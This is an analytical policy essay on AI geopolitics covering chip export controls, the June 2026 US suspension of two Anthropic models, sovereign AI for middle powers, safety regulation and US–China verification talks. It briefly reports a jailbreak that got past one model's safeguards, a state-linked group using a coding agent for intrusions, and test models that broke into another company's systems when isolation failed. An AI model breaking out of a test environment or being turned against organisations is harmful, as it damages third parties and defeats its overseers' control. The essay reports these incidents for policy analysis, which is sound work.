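A forecast delay at Moonshot gives some idea of how much chips affect one company's progress. Moonshot released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026, so the next would normally come around January 2027. A person familiar with its operations thinks losing overseas compute could delay that release until mid-2027. If losing rented chips sets Moonshot back about six months, having more chips from the start would probably have brought its models forward too, though by less if it was already getting most of what it needed.

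More American chips would probably have given China more compute. The Institute for Progress argues that imports would add to Huawei's output without displacing it, because Huawei can't meet Chinese demand. It estimates that without exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the compute produced in 2026 as China, and that sales of Nvidia's older chips would greatly reduce this advantage. Access to capital would still have limited Chinese companies. Chan lists it among the Chinese industry's constraints, and Caixin Global (2026) reports that the latest Stanford AI Index put American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion.

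But controls have also given Chinese developers more reason to economise on compute, adapt their software to Huawei's chips and build on open models. That benefit is unlikely to outweigh the loss of chips, because a company with plenty of chips can use the same efficient methods and also run more experiments and serve more users. Controls have therefore probably delayed China's best models by some months and limited how widely Chinese companies can offer them, but have done little to stop people elsewhere from using models already released. Chan expects the gap to widen in the near term as Chinese developers switch to domestic hardware, and the industry to be less vulnerable to foreign restrictions after the switch.

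## Access to leading AI models and the position of states that do not build them

Chip controls do little to stop foreigners from using leading models over the internet. In June 2026 the United States issued an order that restricted this use directly. The order made a leading public model unavailable to everyone, including Americans, for almost three weeks.

### The June 2026 order

Anthropic had recently released two models. Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software, was available only to selected organisations. Fable 5 was a public version with extra safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model, in the United States or elsewhere. The requirement also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

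*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that an "is informed" letter of this kind immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company, without public consultation. BIS had used such letters before to block chip sales to China. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

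The government's stated reason was a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards that exposed its hacking abilities. Gold writes in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, reported the jailbreak. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the technique could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

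Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes this. It describes a narrow technique that had turned up a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in law. Tech Policy Press mentions another possible motive, a fear that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, but this rests on a single source. The letter gave no details of the security concern, so outsiders had little basis for judging who was right.

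On 26 June a second letter allowed certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and the next day Anthropic began to restore access to Fable worldwide (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable came back with tighter safeguards.

The order, which the law firm Mayer Brown called unprecedented, had a weak legal basis. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users from countries such as Russia and China but restricted all foreigners. The deemed-export rule covers the "release" of technology. BIS had said in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology is not a release, and Fable users see only the model's answers, not its weights.

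The government could reply that access amounts to release because users can distil a model, training a similar one on its answers. But the same rule exempts software in the form that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the original program from it. If that possibility doesn't make releasing a program an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model one. Rozenshtein suggests more narrowly that particular answers, such as working attack code, might count as controlled technology, but the letter named only the models. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order, and the government lifted it a week later.

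### A cut-off by an ally

G7 leaders met in France three days after the order. President Macron welcomed Washington's recognition that such models can be dangerous but called its reaction "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026). He promised more money for French AI as insurance. He also warned that nobody would buy American AI that might stop working at any moment, according to Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give approved countries or companies access to the best American models.

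Politicians from across the French spectrum called for independence. Journal du Net's *L'Europe s'inquiète après la désactivation de Mythos 5 et Fable 5* records such calls from Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the far left and Jordan Bardella on the far right, while the centrist Gabriel Attal compared Anthropic to the Strait of Hormuz. In Britain, the MP Al Carns complained that hospitals had been piloting the model when a foreign government turned it off (Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic*).

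Companies usually plan for a supplier going bankrupt or suffering a technical failure, but Anthropic was solvent, its computers worked and it wanted to keep selling. Woodward and Rogoyski note that customers who reached the models through the major cloud platforms lost them at the same time, because the duty to obey fell on Anthropic. Buying the same model through two clouds therefore gave customers no protection, though having another developer's model ready would have.

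The June order discriminated by nationality, as geopolitical restrictions do, but it grew out of a dispute between the American government and an American company. Earlier in the year the government had tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. No measure of relations between France and the United States would have predicted that French users would lose access that week. Customers in allied countries are exposed to political risk inside the United States as well as to disputes between governments.

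Still, the order was short-lived, it concerned misuse of the models for hacking, and Americans lost access too, so it would be wrong to treat it as an attack on allies. Other companies' models kept working. American developers also earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which gives them and their government a reason to avoid long interruptions.

Woodward and Rogoyski expect governments to use the power again now that one has shown it can be used. Other decisions in 2026 partly support this view. The White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners. Later in the year, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, it told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold unreleased models until American authorities had judged them secure. As a result, Britain's AI Security Institute, the best-funded government body that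 regularly tests such models, could not evaluate them. Britain regained access in October after lobbying Washington, but its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to promise that the arrangement would last. Allies seem more likely to face delayed or selective access than another sudden shutdown.

### Dependence, layer by layer

Woodward and Rogoyski call the United States and China "producer states" and all other countries, to varying degrees, "dependent states". The division is useful but crude, because the producers also depend on other countries, above all for Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese chip factories. A country can also be much more dependent in some parts of AI than in others.

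| Layer | Who controls it | What a foreign government can do |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Mostly American designers, with Taiwanese and Dutch manufacturing | Refuse new chips, though installed ones keep working |
| Data centres | The United States and China, with about 90% of frontier compute | Cut off rented capacity |
| Models | American and Chinese developers, with all 50 of the top-ranked models | Withdraw a closed model within hours |
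| Data | Largely each country's own institutions | Gain access to what customers send abroad |
| Talent | Researchers who can move, and the few companies that train frontier models | Attract researchers or restrict their visas |

Woodward and Rogoyski take the 90 percent estimate from an April 2026 index by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The figure roughly agrees with the estimates of American and Chinese compute by Epoch and ChinaTalk.

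The layers differ most in how quickly a cut-off causes harm. A country that can't buy new chips can keep using its old ones for years, whereas the June order stopped some businesses in the middle of a task.

Most countries start from their strongest position in the data layer, since their hospitals, tax offices and companies already hold their own records. They give up some control over this data when they use a foreign model. Anthropic, for example, keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, so a foreign ministry's questions would stay on an American company's computers for that time.

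Britain's experience shows that AI talent may do little for a country if foreign companies own its leading labs. DeepMind began in London, but it belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and its best models are American products. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a Stanford finding that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017. Other countries may therefore find it easier to keep their researchers, but much of the practical experience of training frontier models stays inside a few companies.

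The harm from losing access to the best models is probably clearest in cyber defence. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the company's coding agent against about 30 organisations, with the AI doing an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Similar tools also help defenders, and two pilot projects in the British government used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems. If a country loses access, its attackers may still use open-weight models or fraudulent accounts, while its defenders follow the rules.

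That danger is easy to exaggerate. Most successful intrusions still exploit basic weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords. Much defensive work, such as sorting through logs and deciding which flaws to patch first, doesn't need a frontier model.

### What a middle power can buy

Sovereign AI is a state's control over some part of the AI it depends on. Governments use the term for everything from a national supercomputer to complete self-sufficiency, so it helps to ask what each purchase would protect against.

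| Option | Rough cost | Risk it removes | Risk it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed access | Little money, but political concessions | Withdrawal without warning or reasons | A broken promise |
| Domestic data centres | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars for essential work | Loss of rented foreign capacity | Loss of new chips |
| Open-weight models | Free to download, a few million dollars to adapt | Withdrawal of a closed model | No access to later models |
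| Pooled regional projects | Billions, shared among members | Being too small to build alone | Imported chips, disagreement among members |
| Own frontier model | Billions, rising every year | Reliance on foreign models | Imported chips, falling behind |

Guaranteed access is the only cheap way to keep using the best models. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments negotiate published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. Such deals require concessions, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. The terms can also be vague. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes an American programme that gives trusted companies early access to models under membership rules that outsiders don't understand.

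A promise of access is more reliable if breaking it has consequences. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute, quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, wants Europe to secure access by contract, tie it to investment in data centres and back it with credible trade threats. Europe has leverage because American chips depend on ASML's machines. But using that leverage would invite American retaliation and give Washington a reason to find other suppliers, so it is better suited to deterring a long cut-off than to ending a three-week one.

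Domestic data centres and open-weight models protect a state much more together than separately, because a data centre without a model still depends on a foreign developer and weights are useless without chips to run them. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a 100,000-chip cluster costs $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 per chip. Moonshot recommends running its open-weight Kimi K3 on groups of 64 or more chips. At those prices, a group of 64 would cost about $2 million to $3 million. Most middle powers could afford 50 of these groups for hospitals, ministries and power companies, at a total cost of about $100 million to $160 million.

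Even a temporary substitute can be valuable. For example, a bank that loses $2 million for each day without an AI model would lose $38 million in a 19-day interruption. If it could switch to a stored model within a day, it would lose $2 million plus whatever it cost to use a weaker model for the other 18 days. Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer states, to keep an open-weight model in reserve and to practise switching to it.

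No government can recall model weights that another country has already stored, but new releases may stop. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a Reuters report from July 2026 that Chinese regulators were considering limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models. Singh reported that American officials have discussed restricting the use of Chinese open-weight models. Either government could therefore make Chinese models a less reliable fallback for countries that do not build their own. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen argues that Europe needs several model developers of its own, because nobody should count on companies to keep publishing weights.

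States can attempt more by pooling their resources, but Europe's largest project is still small compared with the leaders'. The European Union's InvestAI programme aims to raise €200 billion and includes four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. Together they would have at most 500,000 chips, while a single American site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has about 550,000. Europe would also have to import the chips and pay about twice the US price for the industrial electricity to run them. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen says that Mistral, the French company that many politicians want to support, has "fallen far behind" over the past two years.

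Training a frontier model is a different kind of commitment because the cost keeps growing. Epoch AI found that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has multiplied by about 2.4 a year since 2016. Meanwhile, better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. If a frontier run costs $C_0$ today, then after $t$ years

$$\text{cost of the new frontier} = C_0 \times 2.4^{\,t}, \qquad \text{cost of matching today's model} = C_0 \times 2^{-1.5t}$$

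If a frontier model costs $1 billion today, a state that waits two years can match it for about $125 million, but a new frontier model would by then cost about $5.8 billion. The calculation ignores cheaper hardware, which would lower both figures, and growth in frontier spending may be slowing. A determined middle power can afford to match a two-year-old frontier model. To stay at the frontier, it would have to spend more every year, and it would need researchers and electricity that it may not have.

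Spending so far supports this pessimism. The UAE has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024, yet it still needs American chips. In the CNAS index, about 70 percent of the national AI projects tracked had at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American. Countries that build national data centres often end up depending on American chips instead of an American cloud company.

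Britain's purchases are more realistic. They let it run useful models and test foreign ones, but it isn't trying to match the leaders. The government has committed £2 billion to expand public compute twentyfold by 2030, and a group of British companies is building an open-weight national model. Britain's main AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

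Most middle powers get the best protection for their money from stored open models, enough domestic chips to run them and a negotiated promise of access. Woodward and Rogoyski add that a poorer state would almost certainly gain more security from spending on patches, passwords and monitoring than from training a model.

### The objection from the Global South

Another objection to compute-based controls concerns the Global South, a loose term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The controls make these countries' access to AI depend on a rivalry they have no part in and on rules they had no say in writing. Rich allies tend to get easier terms, while poorer countries have to prove that their chips won't reach China.

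The November 2026 rule partly supports this objection. A Brazilian university generally needs an American licence to get advanced chips, while an American cloud company in Brazil usually doesn't, which favours foreign ownership of Brazil's computing power. A country that rents all its compute and models from American companies is then exposed to the next American order restricting them.

However, export controls are rarely the main limit on poor countries. Even the quota of about 50,000 leading chips in the abandoned Diffusion Rule was far more than most of them could have bought or powered. Kenya is using its geothermal energy to attract data centres but needs foreign partners for the money and hardware. Without any controls, compute would still be concentrated in rich countries, for the same reasons that royalties and investment were in 2001. The fear of diversion also has some basis, as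 the investigation of Megaspeed suggests. The objection is strongest against controls that treat a whole country as suspect when checking individual buyers would be enough.

Controls on models could affect these countries more than controls on chips do, because most of them use AI but few train it. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are not a permanent chokepoint and proposes limiting the use of powerful models as well as the compute for training them. That might close gaps in the controls on China, but without exemptions, a country with no advanced chips could need permission just to use a model. A refusal could seriously harm its security. Costa Rica declared a national emergency in 2022 after criminals locked its government's computers, and small states with old systems gain a great deal from good defensive tools.

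### Concentrated power or new suppliers

In the short run, controls on access concentrate power. The American government gains leverage over allies, who may have to limit their dealings with China to keep their access. It also gains influence over its own companies. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that leading developers besides Anthropic have accepted government approval of the customers for their most advanced systems. An approved customer can find and fix flaws in its software before its competitors get access to the model. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that if safety measures can also serve as political leverage over industry, people should judge them partly by their effect on democratic accountability.

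Controls also give foreign customers a reason to leave American suppliers. According to CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic relations, European and Asian customers have begun looking for less erratic suppliers than the United States, and China offers cheap open-weight models. This is plausible, but looking for a new supplier is much easier than switching to one, so figures on American developers' foreign sales before and after June would be better evidence. Politicians' promises are also weak evidence of the order's effect, because much of the push for sovereignty came before it. The European Commission, for example, had announced its plans to support European AI before the order.

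How quickly a country can find an alternative depends on what it wants to replace. A company can switch to another American developer in days. It can adopt a Chinese open-weight model in weeks or months, with some loss of quality, especially for hacking and cyber defence. New data centres take years, and Britain's planned £750 million national supercomputer is not due until 2030. Europe's alternative to GPS took well over a decade. Alternative frontier models may never appear, since Woodward and Rogoyski find no third country on a credible path to building them independently.

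Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the United States can't stop the spread of frontier AI through export controls. Woodward and Rogoyski agree that such controls may eventually fail, but point out that a country shut out for months or years suffers harm in the meantime. China will therefore probably benefit most from customers leaving American models for at least the next several years. Power over AI would then be divided more evenly between two states without spreading to many others.

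Washington could slow that shift by limiting its own freedom to cut countries off. In Clayton and colleagues' model, this kind of commitment can benefit the country that makes it. For AI, it could mean publishing the grounds for withdrawing a model, consulting allies beforehand and keeping access open for their cyber defenders when the public loses it. Allies would have to believe that a future administration would keep the commitment before they gave up building alternatives.

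## How rivalry affects rules for powerful AI

A government that fears a rival's progress in AI has a reason to regulate its own developers as little as it can. The usual reasoning, known as the race argument, is that a lead in AI will bring a decisive advantage over other states, that safety rules slow the leader down, and that rivals will not slow down to match.

American officials openly describe AI as a race with China. "Whoever wins SI wins," President Trump told reporters in November 2026, using his administration's abbreviation of "super intelligence", its term for AI, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had earlier warned that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. The law professor Gilad Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls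 the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it fails even if national security is all that matters.

### What a lead is worth

Abiri's main objection is that leads in AI don't last. The gap in test scores between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. But measured in time, the American lead has averaged seven months since 2023, so it looks short but persistent.

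A short lead could still be decisive if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead when its models become good enough to double the pace of progress. By the time the follower reaches the same point, the leader has made fourteen months' worth of progress at the old pace, so the gap in ability has doubled even though the follower is still seven months behind in time. But the lead is decisive only if the leader can use those seven months to do something the follower can't later undo, and the follower can't steal or distil the better models in the meantime.

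Bessent makes a more modest case, that American developers must stay ahead because their models are the best defence against dangerous Chinese ones. The best American models are much better than Kimi K3 at finding and exploiting software flaws, which also makes them more useful to defenders. But Bessent was wrong to add that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 used Anthropic's own coding agent. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while running with reduced safeguards in a test that OpenAI believed was sealed off. Woodward and Rogoyski blame inadequate isolation and the decision to disable safeguards, both of which a safety rule could address.

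### What safety rules cost

How much a rule harms competitiveness depends on the rule. In May 2026 the White House was about to issue an order asking developers to let the government examine new models for 90 days before release. It postponed the signing over fears for American competitiveness and cut the period to 30 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The delay reportedly followed calls to Trump from technology executives and his former AI adviser David Sacks (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

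Even if a developer lost all 30 days, it would keep about six months of a seven-month lead. It would probably lose less, because it can train its next model while officials test the current one. The delay also doesn't grow with each release, because every model comes out a month later than it otherwise would. The developer would still gain customers and revenue later. A limit on training would slow research much more than a fixed wait before release.

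Abiri argues that good regulation often speeds up innovation because clear rules reduce uncertainty. Much of the research behind this claim concerns environmental rules, and one review found that their effects on competitiveness are generally small. But carmakers, for example, compete over many years, so a cost that hardly matters to them might matter in an industry where companies are only months ahead of their rivals.

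### If rivals will not slow down

Neither the United States nor China has shown willingness to slow down alone. China's Foreign Ministry has dismissed American technology leaders' calls to pace AI development as "fear-mongering". Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and that China wanted to stop American progress because China was behind, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

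It doesn't follow that a state should drop its own rules. Suppose that skipping a rule raises a state's chance of winning the race by $w$, and its chance of a disaster caused by its own models by $d$. Skipping the rule pays only if

$$w \times \text{cost of losing the race} > d \times \text{cost of the disaster}$$

If $w$ is 2 percentage points and $d$ is 1, losing the race would have to be more than half as bad as the disaster for the race argument to hold. A rule prevents less harm if the rival would cause the same disaster anyway, so the argument is strongest for dangers that any developer could impose on the whole world, such as help with making a biological weapon. It is weakest for harm that a country's models do mainly at home, as in the Hugging Face case.

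Abiri replies that racing also makes the worldwide dangers worse, because each state uses the other's haste to justify its own. That is a good reason to want an agreement, but a state that can't get one still has to decide which rules to adopt on its own.

### How fear brings governments in

Rivalry also pushes governments towards more control over AI. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that the best public models could complete more than half of a realistic simulated attack on a company network, at about £65 an attempt. The best models eighteen months earlier had made almost no progress. A government that sees such models as potential weapons is unlikely to leave decisions about them entirely to their makers.

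In May 2026 the US testing centre CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine their models before release. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the centre had already completed more than 40 evaluations, often of model versions with weakened safeguards.

Trump signed the shortened order on 2 June. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, agencies develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and to choose those partners with officials. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

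The export order against Anthropic followed ten days later. The White House then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 as well. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer" and that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement. A White House official later denied that the government approves or rejects releases and said that all cooperation was voluntary, according to the Greek news site Reporter, citing CNBC.

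The Ethical Tech Project, an American nonprofit, has proposed five questions for judging any such review. Its August 2026 framework, announced by The Ethical Tech Project (2026), also calls for release by default when time runs out. The public record answers the questions poorly:

| Question | What the order and later reports establish |
|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | A classified threshold of hacking ability, which the NSA's director applies |
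| How long can review last, and what then? | Up to 30 days' access; the order doesn't provide for what follows |
| Who gets access, and by what criteria? | Officials and the developer choose together; the order sets no detailed criteria |
| How can a developer challenge a decision? | The order provides no appeal and creates no enforceable rights |
| What will the public learn, and when? | The order doesn't require publication |

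According to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026), the administration finished the detailed framework in August but would not disclose its contents. It still hadn't published the framework by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

Some secrecy makes sense, because a published hacking test would show developers what to train for and attackers what the government fears. That doesn't justify hiding the deadlines or the grounds for choosing partners. In principle, a developer doesn't need an appeal because it can decline to take part, but declining looks risky after the order against Anthropic. The review also wouldn't cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone design a pathogen.

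American security fears have also made testing less international. In September, the White House asked for new models to be kept from British testers. An official described this as White House policy for every new frontier model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, although Britain's AI Security Institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

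### What rivals could count

An agreement to limit AI would need something that both sides can count, a way to check the count, and a response if one side cheats. Computing power is the best candidate for what to count. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that large training runs need visible buildings and a great deal of electricity, that suppliers can withhold chips, and that the number of calculations can be measured. Algorithms and files of model weights have none of these properties.

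European Union law already places extra duties on models trained with more than $10^{25}$ calculations. The number of calculations in a training run is

$$\text{chips} \times \text{calculations per second} \times \text{share of top speed achieved} \times \text{seconds}$$

At 40 percent of their top speed, 10,000 H100 chips would reach the EU threshold of $10^{25}$ operations in about 29 days, and 1,000 chips would take nearly ten months. A cap on chips therefore also limits how quickly a state can train large models. But better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. After sixteen months, a developer that stayed just below the threshold could match performance that once took four times as much compute, so negotiators would have to keep lowering a compute limit to hold performance down.

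### What inspectors could check now

Ansari rates 20 hardware-based methods for monitoring compute, verifying claims about it and enforcing limits, from deployable to speculative. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine methods that could work within about a year. They suggest that export enforcement could serve as a trial for checking compliance with international agreements.

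| Check | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Available now | They omit chips that developers own themselves |
| Power use and heat | Available now for finding large sites | Climate simulations can look like AI training |
| Inspectors on site | Available now | Intrusive, and the operator can stage a false scene |
| Signal timing that locates chips | About a year | It reveals where chips are, not what they do |
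| Software that recognises AI training | Available now if the operator cooperates | Nobody has tested it systematically against deliberate disguise |
| Meters built into chips | About 5½ to 8 years to widespread use | No working prototype |

Software that recognises AI training has reached 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, but most of its alarms can still be false when training is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 computing jobs are AI training, and the software classifies 95 percent of each kind correctly. It would catch nine or ten of the training jobs but also flag about 50 other jobs, so about five out of six alarms would be false. Inspectors can use such software to decide where to look, but not to prove a breach.

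Inspections can fail too. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 American indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. The men allegedly sent servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers. One allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors could have caught this by switching the machines on, but a state has far more resources for deception than three men.

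Ansari's main finding, in April 2026, is that the methods a treaty needs most are the least mature. Meters built into chips would be the most useful check on a training limit. The H100 already counts its own calculations, but engineers designed those counters for finding faults, and whoever controls the chip's internal software can access them. A secure meter would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Even if work had begun in April 2026, secure meters would not be widespread until late 2031 at the earliest. By then China may make many more of its own chips, which would need meters too.

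With today's methods, two rivals could declare their large data centres, let inspectors count the chips, and use power and satellite data to look for undeclared sites, but neither could reliably verify what the other had trained.

The response to a breach has to come before the cheater gains much. A training run of $10^{25}$ operations that takes 29 days could start and finish between twice-yearly inspections. Ansari reviews a proposal for chips that stop automatically after a set number of calculations, but this also depends on immature hardware. The injured side could instead resume its own training or cut off the cheater's supply of chips, though a cutoff hurts only a rival that still needs those chips.

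### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and both governments made the agreement public, according to BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024).

In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue in November. Technology consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for warning each other (*US, China plan AI incident channel*). Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested that the channel should cover, for example, an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down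 a hospital. As of 17 November, public statements had not covered who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

Before the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The main result he announced afterwards was an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The understanding covers far more than nuclear weapons, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes it. The Chinese news agency Xinhua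 reported only that Xi had proposed working together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

The understanding would be hard to enforce even if it were written down. Neither side has said what counts as a major action, and an outsider can't see whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or approved it in two seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

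Trump's position on wider rules is unsettled. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He then told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules, but not ones that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value".

### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, states agreed in Geneva to start drafting international rules on lethal autonomous weapons. A person activates these weapons, which then select and attack particular targets on their own. The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

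Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states proposed negotiating a binding protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict others. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, citing Reuters, reported that about 100 states supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel argued that existing humanitarian law was enough. Russia also contested the agenda and tried to limit the European Union and other observers to one session at the end of the week.

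At UN talks on autonomous weapons, some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). Government experts have 2027 and 2028 to write a text and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

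The result is modest after more than ten years of discussion, and it commits no state to giving up a weapon. Supporters of a ban could probably finish a treaty sooner by negotiating outside the convention, where opponents would have no veto. But that treaty would not bind the United States or Russia unless they joined.

### Whether export controls help or harm agreement

Export controls could help rivals reach an agreement in two ways. The United States could offer to ease them, and they preserve a lead that it can partly use for safety work. A developer seven months ahead can take a month for testing more easily than one that is a week ahead.

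So far there is little sign that Washington has used chips to obtain safety commitments. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said in September that export controls were not on the agenda for the AI talks. Trump has suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, but he tied this to the chips' age, not safety. Washington's leverage may also be shrinking. Bessent reported few Chinese orders for the H200 as China builds its own chips, though he thinks Chinese chipmakers are many years behind (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

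Controls have not destroyed all trust, since the Shenzhen understanding came three days after Washington restricted rented compute. But that understanding requires neither side to give up chips or admit inspectors. A more demanding agreement would be harder to reach if Beijing believed inspections were another way to hold China back, and controls aimed at China make that belief more plausible.

The greater harm may be an unreliable count of chips. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's estimate of the chips smuggled into China differ by about 1.3 million, or 130 times the 10,000 chips in the example above, so a treaty could start from a badly wrong inventory. The November rule may add to the problem. Most of the known overseas compute linked to Chinese companies was in three Malaysian data centres, where American suppliers and a third government could monitor it. If the companies move their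 training to China or to smaller, undeclared sites, that training will be much harder to detect.

BIS could reduce this harm by licensing some rented compute on condition that the chips report their location and independent auditors check who uses them. Beijing would probably find this easier to accept than inspectors in China, and both governments would learn which checks work.
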